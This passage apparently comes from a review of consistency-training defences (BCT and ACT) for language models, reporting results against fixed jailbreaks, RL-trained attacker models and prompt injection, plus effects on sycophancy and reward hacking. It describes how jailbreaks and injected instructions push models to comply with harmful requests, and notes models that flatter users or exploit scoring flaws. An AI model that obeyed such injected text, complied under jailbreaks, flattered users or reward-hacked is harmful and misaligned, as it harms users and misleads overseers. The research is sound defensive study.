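$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

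If the initial model samples y from its own probabilities, the average BCT loss is the KL divergence between the initial model's distribution over responses to x and the trained model's distribution over responses to x′, plus a constant. BCT is then the virtual adversarial penalty with a fixed clean prediction, applied to whole responses without searching for a perturbation.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state. At each layer ℓ and token position t, a language model holds a vector of activations h. ACT penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts:

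$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\,\big\|h_{\theta}(x')_{\ell,t} - h_{\text{init}}(x)_{\ell,t}\big\|_2^2$$

The penalty in activation consistency training (ACT) closely resembles the squared distance between logits in adversarial logit pairing, but it covers activations at every layer. The clean activations come from a frozen copy of the initial model, so the network can't lower the penalty by shrinking both sides of the pair, as it can with logit pairing. ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

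The largest difference is in how the pairs are made. Adversarial logit pairing attacks the current network at every training step, whereas Irpan and colleagues prepared their wrapped prompts in advance. They kept only jailbreaks that worked on the initial model and did not search for new ones as the model changed. Image defences trained with a weak search often failed against a stronger one, and Irpan and colleagues' method uses no search during training.

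Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean activations into the model while it processed a wrapped prompt. Copying every layer raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%, while copying a single layer raised it to 65%. ACT itself raised it to 64%, less than half the gain from copying every layer, though the copying also covered more token positions than ACT did.

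### Results on fixed jailbreaks

The experiments used four open-weight Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. For jailbreaks, each model trained on 830 to 1,330 pairs built from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. One baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the clean response and lowers that of the response to the wrapped prompt. Another fine-tunes the model on refusals written by an older model.

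The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests with jailbreaks, and the last column covers harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm, attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest, attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 87.5% |
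| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all of the ClearHarm attacks, but the model answered only 73.1% of the harmless prompts (with 105 prompts, the margin of error is about 9 points). Some milder BCT settings caused fewer refusals but gave less protection. ACT had little effect on harmless prompts, but its protection varied widely. On ClearHarm, it cut successful attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3 27B.

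Stopping jailbreaks didn't require consistency with the model's own responses. On Gemma 3 4B, 3.9% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on an older model's refusals, compared with 33.7% after BCT. However, the model fine-tuned on those refusals answered 81.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while the BCT model answered 92.4%. Part of BCT's benefit probably comes from training on jailbreaks with refusals as the targets, much as adversarial training on images provides most of its robustness without a pairing penalty.

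The two losses reduced sycophancy about equally well. On Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with ACT and 79.5% with BCT. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose slightly with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash started out less sycophantic, at 86.0%, and improved only to 86.7% with ACT and 89.2% with BCT.

The jailbreak tests included both types used in training and new ones. The new types test whether the defence carries over to unfamiliar wrappers, but the prompts were a fixed list that nobody had optimised against the trained models.

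### Follow-ups and side effects

A later study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce BCT's success on jailbreaks. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks left the attack success rate on ClearHarm at 51%, compared with 49% before training. Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0% for the same model and benchmark. The untrained model's scores differ by 27 points, so the two tests can't have been identical. The training differed too, because Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of the model's own attention weights. No one has yet found which difference matters, so the large reduction may depend on details of the setup.

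Gautam and colleagues also paired two other kinds of internal state: the activations inside each layer's feed-forward network and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Averaged over five models, pairing attention weights gave the largest reduction in jailbreaks, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

Training for one kind of consistency can harm another. After BCT trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. But BCT on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy by more than half on their measure.

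Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. BCT and ACT, unlike TRADES, have no loss on a correct label to keep the clean prediction accurate. Irpan and colleagues therefore discarded harmful requests that the initial model answered even without a jailbreak.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open-weight models to misbehave, then applied several kinds of consistency training. In already sycophantic models, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, although the BCT result could be chance. The models' responses to clean prompts often contained the same flattery, so training reinforced it. By contrast, ACT and BCT lowered the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking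 is less stable than sycophancy, and found that it varied much more between models.

### Attackers trained against the defence

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran the strongest of these tests in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They applied both losses to five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attack model against each defended model. Each attack model wrote prompts, received a score for each response, and learned to write prompts that scored higher.

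A jailbreak may reword the whole request, so the clean and wrapped prompts often shared only about six tokens, the formatting that marks the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. ACT applied only to these shared tokens. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. The trained attacker had up to 40 attempts at each request.

| Model | Fixed, undefended | Fixed, ACT | Fixed, BCT | Trained attacker, undefended | Trained attacker, ACT | Trained attacker, BCT |
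|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

ACT did at least as well as BCT against the trained attacker on every model, the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues had found with fixed jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought may explain this. BCT learns to reproduce a safe chain of thought, while ACT acts before the reasoning begins. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that favoured compliance, the ACT models still refused at least 98% of jailbreaks, but BCT lost its protection on most models.

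One result suggests that the attacker was not very strong. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51%. An attacker who also tried the fixed jailbreaks would have done better. Each test covered only about 100 requests, so part of this gap may be chance, but such a result would be a warning sign in image tests.

Both defences were much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. In these tests, the attacker tried to make the response begin with a particular word. The fixed columns give the average success rate across four kinds of injection. The other columns give the share of examples on which at least one of eight attempts by a trained attacker succeeded.

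| Model | ACT, fixed | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, fixed | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37% | 27.6% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59% | 2.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63% | 1.0% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96–100% | 3.1% | 98–100% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 50% | 17.8% | about 42% |

(The ranges for Gemma reflect two slightly different sets of figures in the paper.)

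On Qwen3-8B, both defences looked almost perfect in the fixed tests, but the trained attacker succeeded on more than half of the examples with ACT and nearly all of them with BCT. Some of the increase comes from counting the best of eight attempts. Even so, the fixed tests were a poor guide to which defence was stronger, since on GPT-OSS-20B BCT did better than ACT against fixed injections but worse against the trained attacker.

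The injection attacker made about 19,200 attempts during training and the jailbreak attacker only about 1,800. The tasks differ in other ways, but this gap may be one reason the jailbreak defences seemed so much stronger. Training the jailbreak attacker for ten times as long would help show how much of the difference is real.

The side effects also differed from those in the earlier study. In the jailbreak experiments, ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and BCT lowered it by 0.4 to 2.4. BCT's main side effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash was more refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, which MMLU doesn't measure.

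*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a more limited test, training on 100 harmful requests paired with published jailbreaks and testing on 100 others in the same format.

Shah and colleagues caution that white-box attacks with access to gradients might evade both defences, and neither they nor Irpan and colleagues report trying such an attack. The reported success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve. The results show that ACT makes jailbreaking harder for an attacker limited to sending prompts, with a small attack model and a few dozen attempts per request. They can't show whether successful prompts are rare or just hard for that attacker to find.
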